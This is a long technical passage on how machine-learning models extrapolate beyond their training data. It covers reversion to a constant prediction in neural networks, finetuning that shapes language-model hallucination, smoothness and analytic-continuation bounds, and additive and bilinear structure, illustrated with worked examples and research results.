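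The other exception occurred without an attacker. The age predictions of the network trained on faces moved towards the constant when the researchers blurred the images, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The predicted age rose as they added more noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, an input can be very unfamiliar and still contain a lot of what a network responds to.

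Later work casts doubt on how general the shrinking is. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) measured the length of the features just before the last layer in a range of ImageNet classifiers. Noise and plain synthetic images tended to have short features, but natural photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes often had longer features than ImageNet photographs. They say that earlier reports of shorter features came mostly from simple networks with a lot of extra training.

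This contradicts a general rule that unfamiliar features shrink, but the features could still be misaligned with the last layer's weights. The layer's response depends on both the length of the features and their angle to the weights. If the features are 20% longer but the cosine of that angle falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the response is 40% smaller. Müller and Hein did not set out to measure this, so their results don't show whether predictions on such photographs approach the constant.

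Language models show a related change in their last layer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the squared length of the final features comes from the largest 10% of their coordinates. On 500 mathematics problems, this share rose steadily over five levels of difficulty. It also rose with longer texts, more answer options, and passages that contradicted what the model had learned. In a small transformer trained from scratch, the features first became concentrated and then spread out again for material the model had mastered.

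That fits the idea that unfamiliar inputs activate less of what a network has learned. But the share stays the same if every coordinate halves, so it cannot show whether the features shrink. Harder problems are also not necessarily less familiar.

The reversion seems to occur with or without normalisation layers. Kang and colleagues compared networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation on digits and photographs, and found similar patterns in all three. Layer normalisation resets the length of the feature vector, so any weaker response immediately after it must come mainly from a change in the vector's direction.

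Normalisation can also cause a different kind of plateau, in which small transformers level off at fixed limits. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* proves that normalisation just before the output bounds the predictions. Normalisation inside the network does not do so by itself, because skip connections can carry large values past it. These plateaus are at the extremes of the model's output range, while the best constant guess under squared error is the average target value. A flat prediction is therefore not enough to show that a network has returned to its best constant guess.

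### Why a network can do both: scaling up and becoming unfamiliar

The outputs of the networks in Kang's theorem grow linearly along rays, and the classifiers become more confident as inputs move further out, which seems to conflict with Kang's findings. These networks have no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number t multiplies the output of every layer, and therefore the prediction, by t. The theorem covers only inputs of length 1 or less, which rules out runaway growth.

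An input can change in length or in direction, and its direction determines how steeply the output rises with length. Suppose that a two-class classifier without biases has a logit difference of 5 for an input of length 1 in a familiar direction, and 0.2 for an input of the same length in an unfamiliar direction. Its confidence is 99.3% on the familiar input and 55% on the unfamiliar one. Multiplying the unfamiliar input by 25 raises its logit difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%.

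Rotating a digit changes the direction of the input and leaves its length almost unchanged, so the prediction can move towards the constant. Brightening every pixel by the same factor increases the length and keeps the direction, so the prediction grows. Adding noise changes both length and direction, and the outcome can depend on the network.

A single input has only two directions, positive and negative, and the training data in the running example already cover the positive one. Going from x = 10 to x = 15 increases the input's magnitude but doesn't change its direction. A ReLU network that has learned the slope 2 can therefore predict 30 at x = 15, even though the optimal constant is 10.

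Hein and colleagues note that their theorem assumes inputs have no upper limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. But even within that range, their classifiers stayed highly confident on the brightened noise images, so the predictions had not returned to the best constant guess.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two findings to the type of network, pointing to normalisation, high-dimensional inputs and the bounded outputs of softmax. High-dimensional inputs matter because they can vary in many directions that the training data do not cover. Softmax explains less, because its bounds also allow a prediction of 100% for one class. Kang and colleagues also found reversion to the best constant guess in networks that predict numbers and have no softmax.

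### Turning the constant into a decision to abstain

Since the constant depends on the loss, a designer can choose a loss whose constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this with image classifiers that could decline to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and declining earned 0.

They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each possible action, and then took the action with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

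0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The average for abstaining is 0, so a network that returns to these averages will abstain. It will start abstaining well before it reaches them, because answering is only worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 80%.

An ordinary classifier trained on the same images falls back on a probability of 10% for each class. It still predicts a class because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

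The researchers compared the reward-predicting network with the classifier on four of the image datasets. Both earned similar rewards on images like those in training. As the shift increased, the reward-predicting network abstained more often and earned more than the classifier by a growing margin, while the classifier almost never abstained. As a best case, the researchers also adjusted a classifier's confidence on the shifted test data and had it abstain below the ideal confidence threshold. The reward-predicting network performed much more like this best-case classifier than like the ordinary one.

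The ordinary classifier is a weak baseline, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training. A simple rule such as "abstain below 80% confidence" would be a fairer comparison, since it would also abstain more often as predictions drift towards 10%. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available and that they wanted to show how much the choice of loss matters.

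The safety of this design also depends on the scoring and the class frequencies. If two classes are equally common and a wrong answer loses half a point, guessing scores 0.25 points on average, so the same network would guess on unfamiliar inputs instead of abstaining. The design also offers no protection in exceptional cases, such as adversarial images, where predictions move away from the constant.

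### Language models fall back on part of their training data

In language models, the examples that determine the fallback can be a small part of the training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied Llama 2 7B, an early open-weight model. Such a model learns first from a large body of text and then from finetuning, a shorter round of training on example questions and answers. Some of those examples require facts that the model never learned. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model reduces its loss on these examples by learning a blind guess, and that it gives the same guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

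They tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to the unfamiliar finetuning questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters in both versions. On unfamiliar test questions, the model finetuned on the first version approached an even split over the four letters, and the model finetuned on the second approached half B and half C. The best constant guess for the whole second finetuning set would have given some probability to A and D, so the unfamiliar examples must have determined the fallback.

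A test with trivia questions separated the effect of these examples from the effect of how often "I don't know" appears in training. One model was trained with that answer only on unfamiliar questions, and it gave the answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another was trained with the answer equally often, but on randomly chosen questions. It gave the answer at about the same rate whether or not a test question was familiar.

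The model's fallback also depended on the rewards. In a further round of training, the model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options was worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

The test questions came from the same distribution as the finetuning questions. They were unfamiliar because the model lacked the facts to answer them, as it did for some of the finetuning questions. The model could therefore learn during finetuning how to respond when it lacked an answer. However, the researchers note that models tend to produce nonsense on questions unlike anything in the finetuning data.

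## What smoothness assumptions buy: from a bounded slope to analytic functions

Far from the data, the predictions of trees, Gaussian processes and neural networks come from the design of the method. We can also start with an assumption about the true function and calculate which values it allows at x = 15. Smoothness assumptions, which limit how abruptly the function can change, are a common choice. Continuity, the weakest of them, allows any value at x = 15.

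### A limit on the slope

Suppose that the function never rises or falls by more than L units per unit of x:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′| for all x and x′

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. The training data have a slope of 2, so L must be at least 2. If L is exactly 2, the function is 20 at x = 10 and can change by at most 10 over the next five units. Its value at x = 15 is therefore between 10, where the hiker is, and 30, the value if the trend continues. The other training points don't narrow this range. For example, the point at x = 9 allows any value from 6 to 30.

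The worst-case optimal prediction is the one whose largest possible error is smallest. A prediction of 30 could be off by 20, if the truth is 10. The flat answer, 20, can be off by at most 10, and every other prediction has a larger worst case. The flat answer is optimal at any distance d past the edge, because the range is 20 ± Ld and its midpoint is always 20. We can therefore choose it without knowing L, although we need L to know how wrong it could be.

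When a function has several inputs, each training point limits the function's value at a query to that point's output plus or minus L times its distance from the query. If L is large enough, the nearest training point sets both ends of the range of possible values, and the midpoint is that point's output. One-nearest-neighbour prediction then minimises the worst-case error.

This argument supports saturation but not reversion. The training average of 10 is at the end of the allowed range at x = 15, so predicting it risks an error of 20. The argument also depends on the slope limit being the same in both directions. If we know the slope is between 0 and 2, the value at x = 15 is between 20 and 30, and the best prediction is 25. Someone who thinks most trends continue might also reasonably accept a larger worst-case error for a smaller typical one.

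### A limit on the curvature

Now suppose that we know the slope at x = 10 is 2, and that the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, stays between −M and M. Taylor's theorem then gives

f(15) = f(10) + 5 f′(10) + (5²/2) f″(c)

for some c between 10 and 15. The first two terms add up to 30 and the last is at most 12.5M in size, so the range is 30 ± 12.5M. Its midpoint is 30 for every M, which makes the straight line worst-case optimal.

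With M = 0.1, the range is 28.75 to 31.25. With M = 0.8, it is 20 to 40, as wide as the range from the slope limit. The range for a given M also widens with the square of the distance, so for M = 0.1 it is 35 to 45 at x = 20.

The eleven points don't exactly determine the slope at x = 10, because the function can curve between 9 and 10. The slope is uncertain by up to M/2, which widens the range to 30 ± 15M. If each output can be off by e, measurement errors widen the range by up to another 11e in each direction.

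The pattern continues with higher derivatives. If we know the value and the first q − 1 derivatives at the edge, and the q-th derivative stays between −M and M, the prediction at distance d is uncertain by

M dᑫ / q!

For d = 5, this is 5M when q = 1, 12.5M when q = 2 and about 26M when q = 4, but only 2.7M when q = 10 and 0.00004M when q = 20. If a single M limits every derivative, as it does for a sine wave, the derivatives at one point determine the whole function. But they are hard to measure, because each higher derivative is more sensitive to errors in the data.

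### Taking the limits from the data

A user rarely knows L or M in advance. Pfister and Bühlmann instead take the limits from the function's behaviour inside the support, by assuming that the derivative of a chosen order q is never more extreme outside the support than inside it. With one input and q = 1, every slope outside the support then lies between s_min and s_max, the smallest and largest slopes inside it.

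Any point x₀ in the support can serve as a starting point. For a query x to the right of the support, the bounds are

lower bound = largest value, over all x₀, of f(x₀) + s_min (x − x₀)

upper bound = smallest value, over all x₀, of f(x₀) + s_max (x − x₀)

If the function is 2x from 0 to 10, both s_min and s_max are 2. From any starting point x₀, both formulas give 2x₀ + 2(15 − x₀) = 30, so the assumption identifies the answer as exactly 30. The earlier limit allowed any slope from −2 to 2, but this assumption allows only 2, the one slope found inside the support, so it rules out both the hiker and the bucket.

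For higher orders, the formulas include the lower derivatives at x₀, as in Taylor's theorem. With several inputs, the assumption applies in every direction, and the direction from the data to the query matters more than the distance. If the function depends on only one input, the bounds can coincide at a query that is far from the data in every other input.

Pfister and Bühlmann prove that a function lies between the bounds if it matches the true function inside the support and respects the derivative limits. They also prove that, on a closed region of limited size, functions with the same derivative limits come arbitrarily close to each bound. For a given amount of noise, predicting the midpoint of the bounds gives the smallest worst-case squared error.

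When the support is an interval and q = 1, the last point of the support gives both bounds, so the midpoint is

f(edge) + ((s_min + s_max)/2) × (x − edge)

This rule can produce a line or a plateau. For 2x, it continues with slope 2. For a sine wave seen over a full cycle, the slopes run from −1 to 1 and average zero, so the prediction stays at the last value. The rule ignores where the slopes occurred, so if a curve starts with a slope of 2 and has levelled off by the edge, the rule predicts it will rise again with a slope of 1.

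The choice of the order q also matters. For y = x² between 0 and 10, the slopes run from 0 to 20. With q = 1, the range at x = 15 is 100 to 200, which misses the true value of 225. With q = 2, the bounds coincide at exactly 225, because the second derivative is 2 everywhere. For exponential growth, the true value is above the upper bound at every order, because every derivative keeps growing past the edge of the training range.

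### Estimating the bounds

In practice, the slopes must be estimated from noisy data. Pfister and Bühlmann's method, Xtrapolation, can start from any fitted regression and uses only its predictions at the training inputs. It estimates the slope at each of these inputs by fitting a low-degree polynomial to nearby predictions, using a random forest to determine which points count as nearby. It then computes bounds with the training points as starting points and keeps the tightest ones. If estimation errors put the lower bound above the upper one, it replaces both with their average.

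In this way, even a random forest can continue a trend. In one demonstration, linear regression fitted two datasets almost equally well inside the support, with errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but only one of the true functions was a straight line. Xtrapolation, starting from a random forest, gave narrow confidence intervals around the line for the linear dataset and wide ones for the nonlinear one.

For a larger test, the researchers simulated 50 datasets in each setting, with 100 to 1,600 points and two or eight inputs. Each input ran from −2 to 2, with a quarter of that range missing. The output followed a line with bends that depended only on the first input, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. As the sample grew, the estimated bounds approached the correct ones when the method started from a random forest, a neural network or support vector regression, but not when it started from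 linear regression, which cannot fit the bends.

With 1,600 points and two inputs, the assumption identified the function outside the support in 22 of the 50 datasets. This can happen when the gap is in the middle. For example, if the slopes elsewhere run from −1 to 3 and the function rises by 3 across a gap of width 1, it must have slope 3 throughout the gap. The plain regression methods performed differently outside the support, but the differences disappeared after Xtrapolation. The researchers gave the function a slope in the gap that also occurred elsewhere, so the assumption always held and the simulations test only the estimation.

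Two real datasets provide a better test of the assumption. In one, the task was to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown. In the other, it was to predict the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from body measurements. The researchers sorted each dataset by crown area or shell length, cut it into eight groups, and predicted each group from the other seven. They used intervals that should contain 80% of the outputs. The standard intervals, from random forests and neural networks, fell short of 80% on some groups, although they did well when the groups were random. The Xtrapolation versions avoided the shortfall but were somewhat too wide. (The gap between the bounds also gives a score for how far a query extrapolates.)

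Pfister and Bühlmann consider this encouraging but concede that nobody can check the assumption from the data. The evidence is also weaker than the number of groups, eight, would imply, because six of them have training data on both sides in the sorted variable. Only the smallest and largest trees or shells lie beyond the training range. An interval that is too wide can contain the right outputs even when the assumption is false.

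### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series, the infinite sum built from its derivatives at that point. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are all analytic. If two analytic functions agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. So if the true function is analytic and equals 2x exactly from 0 to 10, it must equal 30 at x = 15, even without a bound on its slope.

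This conclusion is extremely fragile. Consider a bucket that holds 22 litres and levels off smoothly instead of abruptly:

b(x) = 2x − 0.1 ln(1 + e^(20(x − 11)))

This function is analytic on the whole line. It differs from 2x by less than a billionth from 0 to 10, but at x = 15 it is 22. Exact values in that range would distinguish the two functions, but no real measurement there would.

Polynomials can diverge even faster. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 20, rescaled to the interval from 0 to 10, stays between −1 and 1 on that interval but reaches about 140 billion at x = 15. Adding one ten-billionth of it to 2x changes each training output by at most 0.0000000001, but raises the value at x = 15 from 30 to about 44.

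Trefethen (2019) proves this in general in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*. If the known values have any error, analyticity alone puts no limit on the function outside. Exact data determine a unique answer, but that answer is too unstable for the problem to be well-posed.

Limiting the function's size makes the problem well-posed again, but the limit has to apply to complex inputs as well as real ones. An analytic function extends from the real line to nearby complex numbers, a + bi, and its behaviour there controls how quickly errors can grow. Trefethen shows that if the function is bounded on a region of the complex plane, and the data are correct to a certain number of digits, then some fixed fraction of those digits remains correct at each query inside the region. This fraction is below one except in trivial cases.

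### What "stable extrapolation" means

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, calculated this fraction for a function measured at evenly spaced points on an interval. They rescale the interval to run from −1 to 1, so in the running example the query x = 15 becomes 2. They assume that the function is analytic and at most Q in size inside an ellipse in the complex plane whose foci are the ends of the interval. Let ρ be the sum of the ellipse's two half-axes and ε the largest error in the data. Apart from some factors that matter less, the error at the rescaled query x is at most

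Q × (ε/Q)^α, where α = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

The exponent α is the fraction of digits that survive. It is 1 at the edge of the data and falls to 0 where the ellipse crosses the real line. If the data are correct to ten digits relative to Q, the following numbers of digits survive, in the original units of x:

| Query | Ellipse reaching x = 20 | Ellipse reaching x = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
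| 12 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 30 | no guarantee | 1.3 |

Extrapolation is weakly stable here, meaning that the prediction error goes to zero as the data error does, but slowly. With the larger ellipse, α is 1/2 at x = 15, so the data must become 100 times more accurate for the prediction to become 10 times more accurate. Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other method can achieve a better rate in general.

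Their own method fits a low-degree polynomial by least squares. A higher degree fits the function better inside the interval but amplifies the noise exponentially outside it. For N + 1 points, the degree is the smaller of ½√N and log(Q/ε)/log ρ, rounded down. With eleven points, N = 10 and ½√N is about 1.6, so the recommended degree is 1 unless the noise is very large. The least-squares line predicts 30 and is far more stable than the degree-ten polynomial.

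If the errors can follow the worst possible pattern, adding more points stops helping after a certain number. The effect of independent random errors keeps shrinking as points are added, but only in proportion to 1/√N.

The size of the ellipse is hard to judge from data at real inputs. The function 1/(1 + x²) is a smooth bell shape along the whole real line, but it becomes infinite at the complex inputs i and −i, so the guarantee from data between −1 and 1 ends at about x = 1.41. The formula for the rounded bucket breaks down at 11 ± 0.16i, so its ellipse reaches only to about x = 11 and the guarantee does not cover x = 15.

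The shape of the region where the function is bounded also matters. Trefethen considers a function that is bounded only in a narrow channel extending one unit to each side of the real line, with data across the end of the channel. The number of correct digits falls by a factor of ten every 1.47 units. About 6.3 units away, it has fallen by a factor of 15,000, so getting three correct digits there requires 45,000 digits in the data. Weierstrass's classical method, which moves along the channel by computing each Taylor series from the previous one, reduces the number of digits by a factor of 26 million over the same distance.

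For many functions these figures are too pessimistic. Trefethen points out that functions in applications are usually analytic everywhere except at a few isolated points and cuts. Ratios of polynomials can often continue such functions well, but relying on this requires a further assumption about the function.

### Functions of many inputs

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) extends this approach to functions with many or infinitely many inputs. The training inputs are spread evenly over a box in which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. The test inputs come from a larger box, in which coordinate i runs from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ, and can all lie outside the training box.

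The smoothness assumption works like a budget. Each coordinate has its own ellipse, which extends past the edge of the interval by some distance eᵢ and costs bᵢ per unit of that distance. The cost is high for inputs in which the function is less smooth. The function must be analytic, and at most 1 in size, for every combination of ellipses within the budget B:

b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + ... ≤ B

With m training points, the error anywhere in the test box then shrinks roughly in proportion to

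(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

plus a term for noise. Here p is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller p means faster progress. The main condition is

b₁(r₁ − 1) + b₂(r₂ − 1) + ... < B, where rᵢ = (ωᵢ + √(ωᵢ² − 1))^(2/p − 1)

and the products bᵢrᵢ must also shrink quickly enough as i grows.

This condition is strict. For p = 1/2, the error falls roughly as 1/m. If the test box is twice as wide as the training box, which corresponds to x = 15 in the running example, each rᵢ is about 52. Predicting one unit past the training edge then requires the function to be analytic and bounded on ellipses that extend about 51 units past that edge in all coordinates at once. For a test box 10% wider than the training box, an extension of 2.8 units is enough.

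The test box can be much larger in coordinates that matter little. Suppose that bᵢ is a small constant times 1/i⁴ and that ωᵢ = √i, so the test box gets wider without limit as i grows. The error then falls at a rate of nearly m^(−3) in the training box and nearly m^(−1.25) in the test box.

Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". With one input, the error inside the training interval falls exponentially as the polynomial gains terms, but the error of stable extrapolation falls only as a power of the number of terms. With very many inputs, the error falls only as a power even inside the training box, and extrapolation keeps the same power if all sides of the test box are longer by the same suitable factor. Extrapolation is then little harder than prediction inside the box, which is itself harder than with one input.

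In experiments, the errors often fell under weaker conditions than the theory requires. For a product of 32 simple fractions, one per input, the theory guarantees progress only if the test box is less than 1.34 times as wide as the training box. The error of a polynomial method still fell steadily at 1.8 times the width. The researchers also trained ordinary tanh networks with 15 layers on formulas for an electrical circuit with six inputs and a piston with seven:

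| Function | Width of test box | Error falls as | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | same as training | m^(−0.40) | 5.7 times as much |
| Circuit | 1.3 times | m^(−0.19) | 38 times as much |
| Piston | same as training | m^(−0.44) | 4.8 times as much |
| Piston | 1.4 times | m^(−0.21) | 27 times as much |

More data from inside the training region can therefore improve predictions outside it if the function is smooth enough and the queries are close enough. The larger test boxes contain the training box, but 79% of the circuit's test volume and 91% of the piston's are outside it. On average, only 1.4 of the circuit's six inputs and two of the piston's seven are out of range. The results are consistent with tanh networks eventually leveling off, because the test boxes end well before a plateau would have to appear.

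The theory doesn't yet explain why these networks did so well. Its theorem for neural networks applies to ones specially built to imitate polynomials, with a design that depends on the size of the test box. The trained networks were ordinary ones, built without that information. Adcock and colleagues list this gap as an open problem.

They also tested neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another. For example, one might predict a fluid's later motion from its initial swirl. When the networks were trained on smooth inputs, their errors on rougher inputs still fell with more data, though more slowly the rougher the inputs were. In a problem about flow through porous material, errors fell even on test inputs that jumped abruptly between values. The training inputs were built from normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, so the test inputs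 were very unusual, but the training and test supports were not strictly disjoint.

### Testing the assumptions on a bucket

The rounded bucket b(x) is a useful test of all these assumptions because it is almost indistinguishable from 2x up to x = 10, but its true value at x = 15 is 22.

| Assumption | Range at x = 15 | True of the rounded bucket? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | any value | yes |
| Slope at most 2 in size | 10 to 30 | yes |
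| Slope of 2 at x = 10, second derivative at most 0.1 in size | 28.75 to 31.25 | no |
| Slopes outside no more extreme than those inside | 30 | no |
| Analytic and bounded on an ellipse reaching x = 20 | close to 30, with very accurate data | no |

The bucket's second derivative is almost zero throughout the training range but reaches −10 near x = 11. A curvature limit of M = 10 would hold, but it would allow any value from −95 to 155. Pfister and Bühlmann's bounds would both be 30 to within a ten-millionth, but the correct answer is 22. The narrow gap between them would show only that the slope had been constant so far. Knowing the bucket's size would reveal the mistake, but no practical amount of data from the same range would.

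## Linear, additive and repeating structure: turning an unseen input into familiar parts

Smoothness assumptions limit how abruptly a function can change. Other assumptions concern how the function is built, for example as a sum of separate contributions or as a repeating pattern. If such an assumption is true, an input outside the support can often be broken into parts that the training data cover.

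### One formula everywhere

If the true function is a straight line, exact outputs at any two distinct inputs determine it everywhere. Small errors grow with distance, but at a known rate. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, measure this growth with an error ratio. For each pair of functions that the assumption allows, they divide the average squared difference on the test inputs by the average squared difference on the training inputs. The error ratio is the largest result over all such pairs.

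The ratio is 11 for straight lines with the eleven training points and a query at x = 15. If a fitted line has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the training points, its error is at most √11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.33 at x = 15 and about 3 at x = 100. Without any restriction on the functions, the ratio is infinite.

These limits hold only if the function really is straight. Suppose that the truth is y = 1.8x + 0.02x². The least-squares line through the eleven exact outputs is 2x − 0.3, which is never off by more than 0.3 on the training points. Further out, the small curvature dominates:

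| x | Truth | Line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 72 | 59.7 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 380 | 199.7 | 180.3 |

If the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 1, the eleven points give an estimate of the x² coefficient with a standard error of about 0.034. The true coefficient is only 0.02, so we would rarely detect the curvature from these data.

A function can also become a straight line after a change of scale. A power law such as y = x² is straight if we take logarithms of both x and y, and an exponential is straight if we take the logarithm of y alone. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* compares x² with 4^(x − 1). These differ by at most 0.26 between x = 1 and x = 2, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. The researchers fitted lines to noisy data from the short interval and tested them up to x = 10. When they took logarithms of both x and y, the error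 was 3.2% if the true function was x² and 99.8% if it was the exponential. When they took the logarithm of y alone, the error was 12.8% for the exponential and more than 9,999% for x².

The right scale can make extrapolation very accurate on real data. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from the star to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of the star's mass. Taking logarithms makes this relation linear. A linear regression in logarithms, fitted to 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance, recovered the exponents almost exactly (1.493 and −0.493) and predicted the periods of 481 more distant planets with an error of 3.8%. A neural network had an error of 79% on the original scale and 60.9% with logarithms. Its error stayed high because it still had to continue the straight line outside the training range.

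### Adding up separate contributions

A hotel's price list has one missing entry:

| | Without breakfast | With breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Single room | 60 | 72 |
| Double room | 90 | ? |

If the price is additive, it has the form f₁(room) + f₂(meal). Breakfast then always adds 12, so the missing price is 90 + 72 − 60 = 102. The double room with breakfast is out-of-combination, because both its parts occur in the training data but never together. The functions f₁ and f₂ can have any shape, smooth or not. A boosted model whose trees have one split each is also additive, which is why the one in the earlier example approached 2 at (1, 1), above every output in its training data.

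The prediction again needs a negative weight, here on the single room without breakfast. It is wrong if the hotel charges for breakfast per person, because the true price is then 114. Statisticians call this an interaction, since the effect of breakfast on the price depends on the room.

Covering every row and column is not enough in a larger table. Suppose that a hotel has three room types and three meal plans, and we know only the prices of a single without meals, a double with breakfast and a suite with full board. Nothing in these prices separates the cost of the suite from the cost of the meals. If we also learn the prices of a single with breakfast and a double with full board, all nine prices follow. For example, the suite without meals costs

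(suite, full board) − (double, full board) + (double, breakfast) − (single, breakfast) + (single, no meals)

Johansson and colleagues' example, a square with training inputs in two opposite quarters, has the same problem as the three isolated prices. Both rules that fit its training data are additive, but they disagree on every test input.

Dong and Ma turn this into a theorem for two inputs that each take finitely many values. The training data must cover every value of each input that occurs in the test data. It must also be impossible to sort the rows and columns so that the observed combinations fall into separate blocks. The error ratio is then at most

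(2/λ) × (largest value of test probability / training probability)

The probabilities are those of single values, such as "double room", so the test combinations can have probability zero in training, which is where reweighting fails. The number λ, which comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the table, measures how well connected the observed combinations are and is zero if they split into blocks. In the hotel example, with the three known prices equally likely in training, λ is 0.5 and the largest probability ratio is 3, so the bound is 12, while the actual error ratio is 9.

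Even small interactions can greatly weaken the guarantee on the test error. If the average squared gap between the true function and some additive function is ε, over an equal mix of training and test inputs, the guarantee includes a term of (8τ + 4)ε, where τ is the error ratio. When τ = 9, this term is 76ε.

For inputs that vary continuously, Dong and Ma assume that every pair of inputs has a joint normal distribution and that each input has the same distribution in training and testing. With two inputs whose correlation in training is ρ, the error ratio is at most 2/(1 − |ρ|), which is 20 for a correlation of 0.9 and 200 for 0.99. A further theorem allows interactions within each of two groups of inputs, as long as the groups' contributions add up. Two jointly normal inputs that are not perfectly correlated have positive probability density everywhere in the plane, so the two-input result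 covers shifts too extreme for reweighting but not disjoint support, which the theorem about tables does cover.

Dong and Ma's motivating example is a model that predicts lightning storms from temperature and precipitation, trained on the west coast of the United States and used on the east coast. The two coasts have similar temperature ranges, but the rainy season coincides with low temperatures much more in the west than in the east. The two inputs may not contribute additively to lightning, and Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized". Additivity also doesn't extend the range of any single input, so it would not help with a temperature above all those in the training data.

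The contributions may add up in hidden variables rather than in the measurements. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) considers experiments in which each intervention shifts the average of some hidden variables. It proves that the effects of an unseen intervention are predictable if that intervention is a linear combination of observed ones. For example, data on untreated cells, drug A alone and drug B alone would be enough to predict the effect of both drugs together. The proof requires the shifts to be linear in the doses. Without linearity, the model can still recover the shifts that occurred in training, but it can't use them to predict the shift from a new intervention.

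### A seen point plus a seen difference

The hotel might instead charge 20% extra for breakfast, which makes the missing price 1.2 × 90 = 108. Every price is then the product of a number for the room and a number for the meal, so the table has rank one. A table has rank p if every entry is a sum of p such products and fewer are not enough. An additive table has rank at most two, because f₁ + f₂ = f₁ × 1 + 1 × f₂.

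Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, use low rank to predict beyond the range of a single input. They write the query as a training input, which they call the anchor, plus a difference:

x = x′ + Δ

For x = 15, the anchor can be 10 and the difference 5. The training data contain the input 10 and pairs of inputs that differ by 5, such as 4 and 9, but never this anchor with this difference, so the query is now out-of-combination. In the table below, each entry is the output at anchor + difference, and all the known entries come from the eleven training points.

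| Difference | Anchor 4 | Anchor 5 | Anchor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 18 | 20 | ? |

If the table has rank two, its last row must be a linear combination of the other two. The first two columns determine the weights, −1.25 for the first row and 2.25 for the second, so the missing entry is −1.25 × 12 + 2.25 × 20 = 30. An entry of 20, the answer for the bucket, would give the table rank three.

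Instead of solving tables, Netanyahu and colleagues train two neural networks, f and g, which each output p numbers. The prediction is

f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + f₂(Δ)g₂(x′) + ... + f_p(Δ)g_p(x′)

This is a bilinear form, and the method is called bilinear transduction. In training, it predicts each output from each of the other training inputs in turn, together with the difference between the two inputs. For a new query, it randomly picks an anchor from those whose difference from the query is close to one that occurred in training.

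A sine wave has this form with p = 2, since sin(x′ + Δ) = sin Δ cos x′ + cos Δ sin x′. A continuous function has this form exactly, for some finite p, only if it is a sum of terms that are each the product of a polynomial, an exponential and a sine or cosine. This family is broad, but using the form still assumes that the function belongs to it.

The guarantee for the method has three conditions:

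- Coverage: as in the table above, the training data must cover everything except the corner where the new differences meet the new anchors. A constant κ measures how thin this coverage is.
- Form: the true function must have the bilinear form with p terms, and its values must be at most M in size.
- Variation: in the fully covered block, the true f and g must vary in all p directions. Their weakest variation is σ².

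If the average squared error in training is at most σ²/(4κ), the test error is then at most

κ² (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) × training error

With κ = 2 and M = 3σ, the factor is 20,740. The theorem is therefore mainly useful for showing that the test error goes to zero as the training error does.

The method also works only a limited distance outside the training range. In the running example, no two training inputs differ by more than 10, so the method can predict no further than x = 20. In experiments with functions of one input, Netanyahu and colleagues trained on inputs from 20 to 40 and tested from 10 to 20 and from 40 to 50. The method continued periodic functions accurately, including one that also grew, but its predictions failed at distances outside the training range greater than the range's width.

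It did much worse on a polynomial, even close to the training range. The researchers attribute the success on periodic functions to symmetries that produce low rank. But a polynomial of degree k also has low rank, k + 1, so rank can't be the whole explanation. A large factor in the bound may contribute to the failure, because it would allow a small training error to become a large error outside the training range.

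They also tested the method on predicting where to grasp an object and on simulated robots:

| Task outside the training range | Linear model | Neural network | Same rewriting, no bilinear form | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp points on mugs, bottles and teapots | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reach a target | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push an object to a target | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
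| Strike a ball of unfamiliar mass | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Move a ball with a robotic hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

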